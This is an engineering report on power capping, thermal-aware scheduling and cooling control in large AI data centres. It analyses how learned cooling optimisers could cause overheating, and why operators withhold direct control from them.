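The most detailed account of power management at a large AI site is Meta's *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 150 MW site with about 83,000 GPUs. Each GPU can draw 1,200 W, but Meta planned for a limit of 960 W. Its simulations suggested that lowering the limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W would cut power by 17% and performance by only 5%. Meta estimated that the site could power about 86,000 GPUs at 960 W but only 74,000 at 1,200 W, and that the larger number would do about 11% more work in total.

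Meta had to set a power limit for the GPUs 6 to 12 months before they were generally available. For some new servers, planning has to begin before the chips have been made, according to Li, Piga and colleagues (2026). After installing the GPUs, Meta measured their actual power draw and raised the limit to 1,020 W.

A program called Dimmer then adjusts the limits during operation. It averages each device's power over seven seconds and starts lowering GPU limits when the average reaches about 97% of the device's rating. A training job runs at the speed of its slowest GPU, so Dimmer spreads the cut across many GPUs instead of slowing a few severely. It also chooses which jobs to cap first based on their size, so that a local overload does not slow a very large job.

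In one test, engineers lowered a device's limit by 22% and ran a demanding job for a minute. Dimmer reduced the lower-priority GPUs to their minimum setting, which cut the average power of their servers by only about 7%. The GPUs stayed capped for six more minutes. Meta estimates that Dimmer adds about 2% to the cluster's total output.

Inference servers can also move power between their GPUs. In *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026), eight GPUs share 4,800 W, and each can have a limit of 400 to 750 W. The software gives more power to whichever GPUs need it to respond on time, rather than 600 W to each. How much a GPU needs depends on whether it is reading requests or generating answers.

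Training causes rapid power swings even when the peak is limited, because GPUs often pause together to exchange data, then resume together. Meta fills these pauses with useless calculations that can draw nearly 800 W per GPU, and reports that this slows training by less than 3%. The extra calculations steady the electrical load, but they use more electricity and add to the heat that the cooling plant must remove.

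### Placing jobs by temperature as well as power

A server can be well within its power limit and still overheat. In *TAPAS*, Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied tens of thousands of GPUs in Microsoft's air-cooled data centres. Inlet temperatures differed by up to 2 °C between racks in the same row. GPU temperatures differed by up to 10 °C within a single server, even when the GPUs were doing the same work, partly because other components blocked the air.

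The team also compared 100,000 random ways of placing 80 virtual machines across two rows. The hottest temperature was about 72 °C in a typical arrangement but above 85 °C in the worst one. Peak power was up to 27% higher than in the best arrangement. The arrangements with the lowest peak power were no more likely to be cool than the others, so a scheduler based only on power could easily choose a hot one.

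Concentrating work on fewer GPUs or servers can save power but create hot spots. When Stojkovic and colleagues ran a language model on two GPUs instead of eight, the server used less power in total, but each busy GPU drew more and the hottest one became hotter. Ullah and colleagues describe the same problem across servers, where packing jobs onto fewer machines concentrates the heat and cancels part of the saving.

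TAPAS, Microsoft's system for placing inference jobs, predicts power and temperature. It learns how each server's inlet temperature depends on the weather and the total load, and how each GPU's temperature depends on the inlet air and the GPU's own load. Its temperature predictions were off by less than 1 °C on average. The team chose simple fitted curves over random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, partly because random forests predicted poorly at temperatures outside the range of their training data.

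TAPAS then applies fixed rules to these predictions. It first rules out rows that would exceed their power limit and aisles that would need more air than the air handlers supply. Where possible, it puts customers' machines, whose work it can't adjust, on cooler servers. It puts Microsoft's own inference services on warmer ones, because it can send their requests elsewhere or switch the services to a smaller model. If it has less than a week of data about a server, it assumes the maximum load.

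| System | Learned or estimated from data | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamo | Power of the few servers without sensors | When to cap, and which servers |
| Thunderbolt | Risk of overload when the meters fail | When to cap, and by how much |
| Dimmer | Correction for inaccurate power readings | When to cap, and which jobs |
| TAPAS | Temperature, power and future load | Placement and limits |

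In a one-hour test on 80 real servers, TAPAS cut peak row power by 20%. In a week-long simulation of about a thousand servers, it cut peak power by 24% and the maximum temperature by 15%. The simulation also suggested that Microsoft could add up to 40% more servers while capping them less than 0.7% of the time. The paper's introduction reports reductions of 17% in temperature and 23% in power on "a large GPU cluster", but these figures match the simulations, not the 80-server test. The evidence that TAPAS lowers peak power is fairly good, but the evidence that it prevents overheating comes mainly from simulation.

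### When load rises faster than cooling

GPUs can go from light to full load in a fraction of a second, but pumps, valves and chillers take longer to respond. In the earlier example of a 130 kW liquid-cooled rack, the coolant loop absorbed 800 kJ per degree. If the rack's load jumps from 60 kW to 130 kW and heat removal rises steadily to match it over three minutes, the loop absorbs about 6,300 kJ of excess heat and warms by 8 °C. A rack that can tolerate a rise of only 5 °C would overheat, even with all equipment working.

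Air-cooled servers can also need more cold air than the air handlers provide. Stojkovic and colleagues put the airflow of an eight-GPU server at 31 m³ a minute with its fans at 80% speed, so an aisle that receives 600 m³ a minute can supply 19 such servers. If 20 run their fans at that speed together, they start to draw in their own exhaust.

Operators can start the cooling early if they know a large job is coming. The Open Compute Project's *Improve Data Center Cooling Facility Efficiency Through Platform Power Telemetry* describes using forecasts of server power to guide the cooling plant. Starting a job in stages also helps, even if the forecast is poor. Before a site opens, operators can test its response with load banks, which are heaters that stand in for servers. In *AI-Factories Infrastructure* (2024), the Uptime Institute recommends specialised load banks that imitate the power and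 cooling demands of AI work.

Cooling and computing may also compete for the same electricity. At Meta's site, a typical main switchboard supplies about 3 MW, and the company planned to use 2.7 MW for computing and 0.3 MW for cooling and other mechanical equipment. Ardestani and colleagues found that the mechanical equipment sometimes drew more than 0.3 MW in summer. If it needs 0.4 MW on a hot afternoon, the servers have to stay below 2.6 MW. Otherwise, the breaker could cut power to both the servers and the cooling.

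*DataCenterGym* (Pathak, Biswas and Roy, 2026) combines these decisions in a simulation. Its controller uses MPC to choose where jobs run, how many to admit and each data centre's target temperature. Every five minutes, the simulation updates each hall's temperature using the same kind of energy balance as in the earlier examples. Servers slow down above 32 °C and reach their minimum speed by 35 °C. At the simulated Seattle site, where the minimum is 20% of normal capacity, a hall at 33.5 °C can do only 60% of its normal work. Jobs then take longer and the queue grows, so a placement that looked efficient at first can delay the jobs queued behind it.

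Pathak and colleagues simulated four US data centres for 24 hours, using job records from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Method | Energy per job | Electricity cost | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send each job to the least busy servers | 2.53 kWh | $18,242 | 27.2 °C |
| Send each job where it adds the least power and cooling | 2.26 kWh | $15,109 | 27.1 °C |
| Plan jobs and cooling together with MPC | 2.20 kWh | $14,424 | 26.3 °C |

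Most of the saving came from considering power and cooling when placing each job. Joint planning used only about 3% less energy per job than the simpler rule, which kept its cooling setpoints fixed. Its advantage was larger when more jobs arrived. At about 1.6 times the normal arrival rate, sending jobs to the least busy servers began to cause throttling, while joint planning kept temperatures close to their targets. It did this partly by admitting less work, so some jobs would have had to wait.

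The simulation gives each data centre a single temperature, so it can't show whether the method would prevent local overheating. The method also assumes that the plant's behaviour is known, which makes control easier than it would be in a real building. Pathak and colleagues left sudden surges of jobs for future work, although these are probably the hardest test for a controller that acts every five minutes.

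### Reducing load at the grid's request

A data centre can use the same controls to help the electricity grid when demand is high. It can delay training jobs, slow batch work or send requests to another region. Paschalidis and Coskun noted in 2020 that data centres suit this role because many can change their power use quickly and over a wide range. Earlier simulations had suggested that taking part could halve a data centre's energy cost, but without any guarantee that jobs would finish on time.

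Suppose a cluster of 256 GPUs cuts its power by a quarter when grid demand is high. If it uses eight-GPU servers like those in Microsoft's study, which draw up to 6.5 or 10.2 kW each, the cut saves at most about 50 to 80 kW. A 100 MW site could free far more power, but one training job might occupy most of its GPUs, leaving few other jobs to slow down.

Less computing also produces less heat, so the cooling plant can save power during such an event. If all the delayed jobs restart together when full load returns, they can overload a breaker or produce heat faster than the slowed cooling can remove it. Restarting them in stages, as Thunderbolt does after a cap, reduces both risks.

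Ullah and colleagues cite a study which found that flexible demand, such as shifting load, can lower costs but increase emissions on a grid with little renewable energy.

### When a forecast is wrong

A forecast can fail when a service becomes unexpectedly popular, a customer starts a new kind of job, or servers restart after an outage. Stojkovic and colleagues found that forecasts of row power were within 10% for most hours. Even their cautious version, based on the 99th percentile of past power, was too low in up to 4% of hours, which could mean about 350 hours a year for a row that runs continuously.

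Suppose the software places jobs on the example row based on a forecast that they will draw 190 kW, but they draw 10% more. The row reaches 209 kW, 4.5% above its limit. A capping system that measures power directly can correct this within seconds, well before a breaker is likely to trip. If the capping system relied on the forecast instead, it would not reduce the load, because 190 kW is below the limit.

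The measurements can fail too. Google found that its meters and their network connections worked about 99.9% of the time. When readings stop and the risk of overload seems high, Thunderbolt stops tasks from using 20–50% of the processor cores on every machine. The highest safe share of maximum power is:

safe share = 1 ÷ (1 + oversubscription)

The example row is 25% oversubscribed, so its servers can use at most 80% of their combined maximum power. This fallback is cruder than an ordinary cap because it can also slow tasks that serve users. The risk is estimated with a simple model of recent power use, which Google set up to act too often rather than too rarely.

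Dimmer has a simpler fallback, in which a server that stops receiving Dimmer's regular signal returns its GPUs to a fixed, safe limit. Dynamo was less protective when data was missing. If it lacked more than 20% of a group's readings, it alerted staff instead of capping power, even though a switchboard overloaded by 5% could trip in two minutes.

Accurate readings matter more when operators run close to the power limit. Meta found that the power supplies in its racks overstated their consumption, which left a hidden safety margin. Correcting the readings let the company use that margin, but the remaining protection then depended more on the correction being right.

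Breakers are the last protection against overload. A breaker responds to the current passing through it, so it can act even if the forecast, the meters and the capping system have all failed. Tripping protects the electrical equipment but causes a sudden outage. Wu and colleagues warned that the computing work may then move to other data centres and overload their breakers as well.

### Shedding load when cooling fails

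The ride-through time depends on the gap between the heat that servers produce and the heat that the plant can still remove. Suppose a hall has a load of 1,000 kW, warms by 1 °C for every 20,000 kJ it absorbs, and is 7 °C below its limit. With these invented values, cutting the load by 30% has very different effects:

| Cooling still available | Time at full load | Time after cutting load by 30% |
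|---|---|---|
| 900 kW | 23 minutes | No overheating |
| 500 kW | 5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| None | 2.3 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

Shedding load helps most when some cooling still works. A cut of only 10% would then be enough to hold the temperature steady. If all cooling has stopped, even a large cut gains little time unless it is close to a full shutdown.

Stojkovic and colleagues apparently simulated a failure that reduced cooling capacity to 90% during a five-minute peak. Uniform capping slowed customers' machines by 22% and Microsoft's own services by 19%. TAPAS left the customers' machines at full speed and moved some of Microsoft's requests to smaller AI models. Microsoft's services ran 10% faster than normal, but the quality of their answers fell by 6%. This is a reasonable response to a small loss of cooling if the operator runs enough services that can temporarily give lower-quality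 answers.

A severe loss of cooling requires operators to turn servers off. In Microsoft's Sydney outage, the one working chiller could remove only about a quarter of the full heat load. Power caps could not have reduced the heat that far, because even idle servers draw substantial power. In Google's stress test of a processor, Thunderbolt's throttling method could cut the processor's power to 34% of the maximum, but a server's memory, storage and fans would still add heat.

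A power-capping system also needs information from the cooling plant. When a chiller stops, the servers may still be well below their electrical limit, in which case a system that monitors only power would not reduce the load. Operators can set the system to lower the permitted load automatically when cooling capacity falls or inlet temperatures rise quickly. This would have been useful in Sydney, where staff began the wider shutdown almost three hours after the voltage dip.

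Even an automatic link would be too slow for some pump failures. Dimmer averages power over seven seconds before it acts, and Dynamo allowed ten seconds for a cap to take effect. By the earlier rough estimate, a 1,000 W chip could reach its temperature limit in three to ten seconds without coolant flow, so the chip's own throttling has to protect it until the cap takes effect.

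## How an optimiser could cause overheating

Most of the overheating described so far began when part of the cooling plant stopped. An optimiser could overheat a hall even when the plant is working, by choosing settings that remove too little heat. It could also make a plant failure worse by leaving less time to respond. No operator has publicly blamed a learned optimiser for a data-centre outage, so this section relies on evidence from other buildings, conventional software and simulations, and on reasoning.

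| Route to overheating | Specific to learned models? | Best evidence | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor reads too low | No | Field: faulty sensors in commercial cooling plants, with no reported overheating | Comparison with other sensors |
| Conditions differ from the training data | Mostly | Simulation, and poorer control in real buildings | Handover to conventional rules |
| The search picks settings that the model gets wrong | No, but learned models are prone to it | Theory, and simulation in another field | Wider margins for uncertain predictions |
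| Efficient settings shorten the ride-through time | No | Experiments and physical calculation | A minimum ride-through time |
| Controllers over-correct together | No | Reasoning, and simulation of related faults | Smaller, slower changes by the optimiser |
| One fault disables the spare equipment too | No | Field: AWS Tokyo, with conventional software | A separate fallback controller |

Ordinary automation shares most of these weaknesses, but an optimiser tends to make them worse because it searches for the permitted settings that use the least energy, and these usually lie close to a limit. A fixed rule that keeps a hall 3 °C cooler than necessary wastes energy, but it also means that an error of up to 3 °C will not take the hall over its temperature limit.

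### A sensor that reads too low

Suppose the limit on server inlet temperature is 27 °C and the sensor reads 3 °C low. When the air is really at 27 °C, the sensor shows 24 °C, so the optimiser treats the hall as having 3 °C to spare. It slows the fans or warms the supply air until the sensor shows 27 °C:

true temperature = reading + error = 27 + 3 = 30 °C

The servers would probably keep running, because 30 °C is below the allowable limit of 32 °C. But the margin is now 2 °C instead of 5 °C, which cuts the ride-through time by about 60% if the cooling later fails. With the same faulty sensor, a fixed rule that held the reading at 24 °C would result in a true temperature of only 27 °C.

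A misplaced sensor has the same effect even if it is accurate. If it hangs beside a cold-air vent, the air at the top of the rack may be 3 °C warmer than the reading, and calibrating the sensor will not correct the difference.

A stuck sensor is worse, because the error has no upper bound. If the reading stays at 26 °C while the setpoint is 27 °C, a PID controller keeps reducing the cooling until it reaches its minimum. A learned model retrained on a reading that never changes may predict that fan speed has no effect on temperature, and the optimiser would then choose the slowest permitted fan speed. Nobody has reported this happening in a data centre.

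Sensor faults are fairly common. In their commercial buildings, Luo and colleagues found sensors whose readings stuck, jumped suddenly or were physically impossible, and others that used different units from the written limits. Automatic checks caught many of the problems in the live data. The team found others only by watching the software closely or noticing that the plant had returned to its conventional rules.

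When only one chiller is running, its sensor and the master sensor measure nearly the same water, so their readings should roughly agree. Comparing them can reveal drift like the 1.1 °C difference between the chiller and master sensors. One set of readings jumped when a technician recalibrated the chillers' sensors.

The main safeguard against a faulty sensor is comparing it with others. If three sensors at the same place read 24.0, 27.0 and 27.2 °C, a controller that uses the middle value works from 27.0 °C and ignores the faulty 24.0 °C reading. This fails if all three have the same error, for example because a technician calibrated them against the same bad reference.

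Detecting a fault is also easier than controlling a plant safely while the fault lasts. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) lists several methods that detect biased or failed sensors in buildings but don't solve the control problem. It found that methods that do address control often rely on narrow assumptions, such as a constant error. The last protection is in the servers, which throttle or shut down when their own sensors detect overheating.

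An intruder who falsified readings or settings could deliberately cause the same kinds of overheating. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (2021) argues that security researchers should examine real-time temperature monitoring as a defence. Such monitoring would work best if it did not depend on the control network.

### Conditions missing from the training data

Zhang and colleagues point out that data from conventional control cover only a narrow range of conditions and settings. A model trained on these data can be accurate for years and then fail in a record heatwave.

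Models built from decision trees, like the one Jadhav and Liu used in their January study of Frontier, cannot continue a trend beyond their data. A decision tree sorts each new case into a group of past cases and predicts a value typical of that group. Suppose the hottest day in the records was 35 °C, and the cooling-tower water warms by 0.8 °C for each extra degree outdoors. On a 40 °C day, the model would still predict the water temperature of a 35 °C day, which would be 4 °C too low. The optimiser might then run too few towers or raise a setpoint that it should have lowered.

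New hardware can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues give the example of an upgrade from 10 to 15 servers per rack, which raises a room's heat load from 700 kW to 900 kW. If the air used to warm by 12 °C as it passed through the servers, it would now warm by about 15.4 °C at the same airflow. Any exhaust that leaks back to the inlets is also hotter, and a model trained before the upgrade has no examples of these conditions in its training data.

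A model can also fail under conditions between those in its training data. In a simulation, Li and colleagues tested a single network that received the number of servers and the temperature limit as inputs. On new combinations within its training range, its average temperature error was 1.22 °C, compared with 0.31 °C for DCoPilot.

The field evidence comes from buildings other than data centres. Ullah and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning performed worse in working buildings as conditions changed. Luo and colleagues describe how a chiller's performance falls gradually as dirt and mineral deposits build up, then improves suddenly when the chiller is cleaned. During their trials, engineers also made several changes to the code that passed the software's settings to the equipment. None of these sources reports overheating as a result, so this route to overheating remains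 hypothetical for data centres.

The usual safeguard compares current conditions with the training data and switches control to the conventional rules if they differ too much. The comparison has to cover combinations of conditions. For example, the records might include a 900 kW load in winter and a 38 °C day with a 500 kW load, but never a 900 kW load on a 38 °C day. Checking each variable separately would not flag that combination, because each value appears in the records.

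Switching from the optimiser to conventional rules does not add cooling capacity, and those rules may not suit a record heatwave either. But engineers can read the rules in advance and work out what they will do at 40 °C.

### A search that finds the model's mistakes

An optimiser can choose a bad setting even when its model is accurate on average. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, or the winner's curse. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated wing design, states it as follows for the option with the highest predicted score:

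expected value of (predicted score − true score) ≥ 0

The option the search picks tends to perform worse than predicted, even if the model's errors average zero across all the options. Some predictions are too favourable and others too unfavourable, and the search is more likely to pick an option whose prediction is too favourable. The gap between predicted and actual performance grows with the number of options and the size of the errors. In *WingBench*, the errors are largest far from the training data, where the search tends to go.

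In a cooling plant, the curse can defeat a temperature limit. Suppose the limit is 27 °C and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. The optimiser considers many energy-saving settings that would all heat the server inlets to 28 °C. It rejects any setting whose predicted temperature, plus a safety margin, is above 27 °C:

| Safety margin | Unsafe settings that pass, out of 1,000 | Unsafe settings that pass, out of 100,000 |
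|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 43 |
| 0.3 °C (one standard deviation) | 0.007 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 °C (two standard deviations) | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

If even one unsafe setting passes the safety check, the optimiser will choose it over every safe one, because it uses less energy. With 100,000 settings and a margin of one standard deviation, the optimiser would choose an unsafe setting about half the time.

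The calculation exaggerates the risk because it treats every error as independent. Similar settings have similar errors, so the search has far fewer separate chances to find a mistake. Luo and colleagues' software used a margin of one standard deviation and considered up to 100,000 combinations, but most were close to the current settings, where the model was probably more accurate.

Testing a model's accuracy does not remove the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a programme that assigns refugees to cities, using data built so that no assignment method could raise employment above the level from random assignment. A standard method that used the same model to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit still reported gains of around 60%. The paper also shows mathematically that this overestimate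 can persist even when the choices are evaluated using a second model trained on separate data.

One possible cause is regularisation, a standard technique that keeps a model from fitting noise by pulling its estimates towards zero where data are scarce. A regularised cooling model could underestimate how much a hall warms at fan speeds the plant rarely uses. This is an inference from a very different field, and there is no published case of regularisation causing a data hall to overheat.

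An optimiser can exploit a wrong equation or an outdated value in a physical model, just as it can exploit errors in a machine-learning model. A PID controller avoids this problem because it does not search through predictions.

Designers can make the optimiser's search more cautious. Zhang and colleagues describe a "pessimistic" model that treats any poorly understood action as if it would halt the plant and incur a fixed penalty. This steers the optimiser away from such actions, even when they would bring real savings.

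Another precaution is to test the controller in a different simulation model from the one it trained in. *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks* (Kirsch, Sgadari and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for a heating network in Italy. In the second model, the controller still cut operating costs by 30% compared with conventional rules.

On a live plant, small changes and prompt monitoring limit the damage from a wrong prediction. If the model predicted an inlet temperature of 26.9 °C and it reaches 27.5 °C, the software can restore the previous settings before making another change.

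### Efficient settings that use up the ride-through time

*WingBench* also notes that a search favours designs whose failures the model cannot detect, because those failures do not lower a design's score. Ride-through time, which shrinks as a hall gets warmer, is easy to leave out of the model.

The published checks on optimisers mostly cover normal operation. Zhang and colleagues set limits on temperature and humidity, but not on ride-through time. In their January study, Jadhav and Liu required enough heat removal, a minimum flow in each loop and a minimum difference between supply and return temperatures. They also capped the supply temperature and rejected any predicted PUE below 1.0. None of these rules covered the loss of a pump or cooling tower.

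Jadhav and Liu's calculation also omits part of the lost margin. When they tested warmer supply water or a lower flow, they kept the return water temperature at its recorded value. In a real plant, the servers would produce the same heat and the water would return hotter. Suppose water normally enters at 20 °C and returns at 30 °C. With the largest changes they allowed, it would enter at 21.5 °C and the flow would be 10% lower, so the water would warm by 11.1 °C and return at 32.6 °C. If the limit on return water is 42 °C, as in their later study, the margin falls from 12 °C to 9.4 °C. If the loop then stopped shedding heat outdoors, it could reach the limit in about a fifth less time.

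If coolant flow is lost, warmer coolant leaves today's high-power chips less time before they throttle. ASHRAE writes that nobody yet knows how much coolant temperatures between 20 and 50 °C affect that time. It also wants tests of how the temperature rise across the coolant loop affects it.

Cutting cooling power at the grid's request deliberately reduces the margin against overheating. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that a small prediction error during such a cut can immediately cause an operator to break its commitments to customers. It cites earlier research for this claim and does not describe a real incident.

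The limits at the plant would not catch this problem, because every setting is within its permitted range. Designers can instead give the optimiser a minimum ride-through time, which turns into a temperature limit that depends on load:

highest permitted temperature = equipment limit − (server heat × required time) ÷ heat capacity

Suppose a hall absorbs 20,000 kJ for each degree it warms, its equipment limit is 32 °C, and the operator wants three minutes of ride-through time. At 1,000 kW, the hall can be no warmer than 23 °C. At 700 kW, it can run at 25.7 °C. A fixed limit on hall temperature would either leave too little time at full load or waste energy at light load.

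Raising setpoints to save energy reduces the margin against overheating, whether staff do it by hand or a machine-learning system does it. Not every optimiser causes this problem. In one test, Zhan and colleagues' software saved energy without making the cold aisles warmer.

### Why an optimiser cannot rescue a rack that loses its coolant

Most optimisers act far too slowly to respond to a pump failure:

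| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| A 1,000 W chip reaches its limit without coolant flow (rough estimate) | 3–10 seconds |
| Older liquid-cooled processors throttle at full load | About 30 seconds |
| Luo and colleagues' software chooses new settings | Up to 1 minute |
| Air-cooled servers have to slow down after cooling stops | At least 1 minute, often several |
| Average wait for the next decision in a five-minute cycle | 2.5 minutes |
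| Longest wait for the next decision | 5 minutes |

If the pumps fail at a random moment, software that takes readings every five minutes has a 10% chance of taking its next readings within 30 seconds. Even if it does, it may need another minute to choose its settings, and the chips will have throttled by then. In Li and colleagues' simulations, each decision covered 15 minutes.

The correct response to a pump failure is simple and needs no prediction, so a faster optimiser would not be the right solution. A local controller with a flow sensor can start a spare pump directly. If that fails, the chips can throttle themselves. This protection needs its own sensors, logic and backup power, and the optimiser should not be able to disable it.

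The optimiser can still affect how serious a pump failure is. Luo and colleagues' software could choose to run one, two or three chilled-water pumps. If an optimiser in a liquid-cooled data centre ran a single coolant pump at light load, the failure of that pump would stop the flow until a spare started. With two pumps running, some coolant would keep moving if one failed. A local rule that always keeps at least two pumps running would protect against a complete stop, though it might use more energy.

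Prediction is more useful for planned events, such as computing jobs, than for events a scheduler cannot announce, such as pump failures. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* describes a ten-minute simulation in which an ordinary controller often let racks exceed 78 °C. A controller that received advance notice of computing jobs adjusted the coolant early and prevented most of these violations. The result comes from a single run, and the model left out very rapid changes in coolant temperature. Common job schedulers can send this notice, but operators would have to build the connection to the cooling plant themselves.

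### Controllers that over-correct together

Two controllers that each work well alone can make a hall's temperature unstable when they run together. Suppose the hall is 2 °C too warm. The local controllers open the water valves far enough to remove the whole 2 °C, while the optimiser lowers the chilled-water temperature enough to do the same. The hall ends up 2 °C too cold, both systems reverse their changes, and the hall becomes 2 °C too warm again.

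In this simplified example:

next error = (1 − a − b) × current error

Here a is the share of the error that the local controllers correct, and b is the share that the optimiser corrects. If both are 1, the oscillation continues indefinitely. If a is 1 and b is 1.2, the oscillation grows, and a room that starts 2 °C too warm becomes 2.4 °C too cold, then 2.9 °C too warm. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the oscillation dies away. Real cooling plants respond gradually, and delays in sensors and pipes can make the oscillation worse.

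The hall could overheat if the swings pushed its temperature past the limit or made a slow-starting chiller switch off just before the load rose. No published account describes an optimiser overheating a data hall in this way, so the route is hypothetical. Badly tuned conventional controllers can also over-correct.

Related problems have appeared in simulation. Li and colleagues found that temperature control was inconsistent from one step to the next when a language model chose each cooling action separately. In the heating-network study, Kirsch and colleagues trained a controller to switch equipment between operating modes. Adding random noise during training reduced abrupt switching about tenfold, with similar operating costs. They attributed this to the controller having a clearer preference between modes, which made a slight change in the readings less likely to reverse a decision.

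Oscillation can damage equipment even when it doesn't overheat the hall. *SCaLE* (2026), a study of control methods that penalise frequent changes, notes that rapid changes in fan speed wear out the fans' electronic drives.

The simplest safeguard is for the optimiser to wait until the local controllers have settled before it acts again. Limiting the size of each change and setting a band around the target in which the optimiser does nothing also help. A minimum time between chiller starts and stops prevents rapid switching, but it needs an exception for emergencies. Otherwise, a chiller that the software has wrongly turned off might have to stay off while the hall overheats.

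### One software fault in several machines

Spare equipment gives little protection against common-cause failures like the one in Sydney. Reliability engineers often estimate their effect with a number called the beta factor, β, which is the share of failures that come from a common cause:

chance that all units fail = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)ⁿ

If each of three chillers has a 1% chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If 5% of the failures have a common cause that disables all the chillers, the probability rises to about one in 2,000. Adding a fourth chiller barely changes this, because the common cause disables it too.

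A software fault can easily make many machines fail together, because one program often controls every machine of the same type. The best field evidence is AWS's Tokyo outage, in which a bug in conventional control software coincided with the failure of several local controllers. People can also cause this kind of failure by hand, as in the Equinix outage in Singapore.

Learned models add a way for a fault to spread, as two hypothetical cases illustrate. If an operator retrained one model for a whole data centre every day, as Luo and colleagues did for their buildings, one day of bad sensor data could affect every chiller's settings the next morning. If the operator also sent the new model to several sites at once, the fault could reach buildings that were supposed to fail independently.

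Operators can reduce this risk by deploying a new model in one part of the plant first and keeping the old version elsewhere until the new one has proved reliable. They can also leave some air handlers or chillers permanently under conventional control. This gives up part of the saving, and it helps only if those units can carry enough of the load and their controllers do not depend on the optimiser's software, network or sensors.

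## Why most operators withhold direct control

Most operators avoid these risks by not letting an optimiser change the plant's settings at all. When Donnellan and colleagues surveyed data-centre owners and operators in April and May 2026, 31% said they would let AI set parameters such as cooling setpoints. The survey asked which operational decisions respondents would leave to AI, "assuming it has been adequately trained with historical data". They could choose as many as they liked:

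| Task | 2025 (630 respondents) | 2026 (613 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

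The drop from 35% to 31% may be due to chance. Random samples of this size can easily differ by up to about five percentage points, and the respondents to an online survey are not a random sample. But about two-thirds of respondents withheld direct control in both years.

The survey gives each respondent equal weight, so a manager with one server hall counts as much as one at a cloud company with hundreds of data centres. Respondents said what they would allow AI to do, not what they already let it do, and the question did not specify the type of AI. Donnellan and colleagues describe the setpoint option as applying "within pre-defined ranges", but the label on their chart does not mention ranges. If respondents saw only the shorter wording, some may have refused broader control than most optimisers need.

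Far more respondents would let AI write operating procedures than choose a setpoint. Uptime Institute (2025) suggested that this may be short-sighted, because some operators treat procedures as paperwork. A wrong step in an emergency procedure could do as much harm as a bad setpoint, although staff have more time to catch it before anyone uses the procedure.

### What the saving is worth against an outage

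An operator who considers direct control has to compare a small, steady saving with a small chance of a large loss. The two are equal when:

added yearly chance of an outage = yearly saving ÷ cost of an outage

Suppose direct control saves 1.5 MW all year and electricity costs $60 per MWh. The saving is 1.5 × 8,760 × 60, or about $790,000 a year. In the earlier example, where a 30% cut in cooling power saved 1.2% of a site's electricity, it would take a site of about 125 MW to save that much. The table also shows two less favourable cases:

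| Case | Yearly saving | Break-even if an outage costs $1 million | Break-even if an outage costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large site saves 1.5 MW | $788,000 | 79 percentage points | 3.9 percentage points |
| Same site, but advisory mode would already save 1 MW | $263,000 | 26 points | 1.3 points |
| Site with 10 MW of computing saves 0.135 MW | $71,000 | 7.1 points | 0.35 points |

The large site would still save money overall if direct control caused an extra $1 million outage every two years, but one extra $20 million outage in 25 years would cancel the whole saving. The second row is the fairer comparison for an operator who already has advisory software, because it counts only the additional saving from direct control. At the smaller site, one extra $20 million outage in about 280 years would cancel the saving, though an outage there would usually cost less.

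Donnellan and colleagues asked respondents what their most damaging recent outage had cost, including lost business and damage to their reputation. Of the 77 who answered, 29% put it below $100,000, 52% between $100,000 and $1 million, and 19% above $1 million. The top category has only about 15 people and no upper limit, so the survey can't show how common a $20 million outage is. The figures also cover outages of every kind, not just cooling failures. In 2025, 43% of 94 respondents had put the cost below $100,000. Outages may well be getting more expensive, but with so few answers, part of the change could be due to chance.

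On these figures, direct control seems worth the risk of a typical outage but not of the worst ones. A $500,000 outage costs less than the large site would save in a year. But a 125 MW site is much bigger than most respondents' sites, so an outage there would probably cost more. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) attributes rising outage costs mainly to the number of businesses that depend on a single data centre or availability zone.

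To show with 95% confidence that an optimiser adds less yearly risk than the break-even figure of 3.9 percentage points, a group of similar sites would have to run it for about 76 site-years without it causing an outage. For the break-even figure of 0.35 points, they would need about 850 site-years. No vendor or operator has published such a record, so an operator has to estimate the risk from engineering judgement.

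### Contracts, secrecy and accountability

The person or company that takes the risk often doesn't get the saving. Many data-centre operators rent space to other companies under service-level agreements, contracts that require the operator to compensate customers for downtime. If the customers also pay for the electricity, they receive most of the saving while the operator pays the penalties. A better PUE would still help the operator compete for customers, but this is worth less than the electricity saved. Managers are also probably more likely to lose their jobs over an outage than to be promoted for cutting the power bill by 1%.

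Operators also have little experience to learn from. Donnellan and colleagues report that few organisations have used AI designed for data centres, and that those that have are reluctant to publish their results for fear of helping competitors. This slows adoption by other organisations and makes it hard for them to find out what went wrong in earlier projects, which would be more useful to a careful operator than another report of savings.

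*Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025) lists other common objections, including loss of control, decisions whose reasoning staff can't see, and doubt about who is accountable. Responsibility is fairly clear when a shift manager approves a setpoint, but when software applies it, the fault might lie with the vendor's model, the engineer who wrote the limits or the technician who calibrated the sensor. A contract with the vendor can settle who pays, but a start-up may be unable to cover a $20 million loss.

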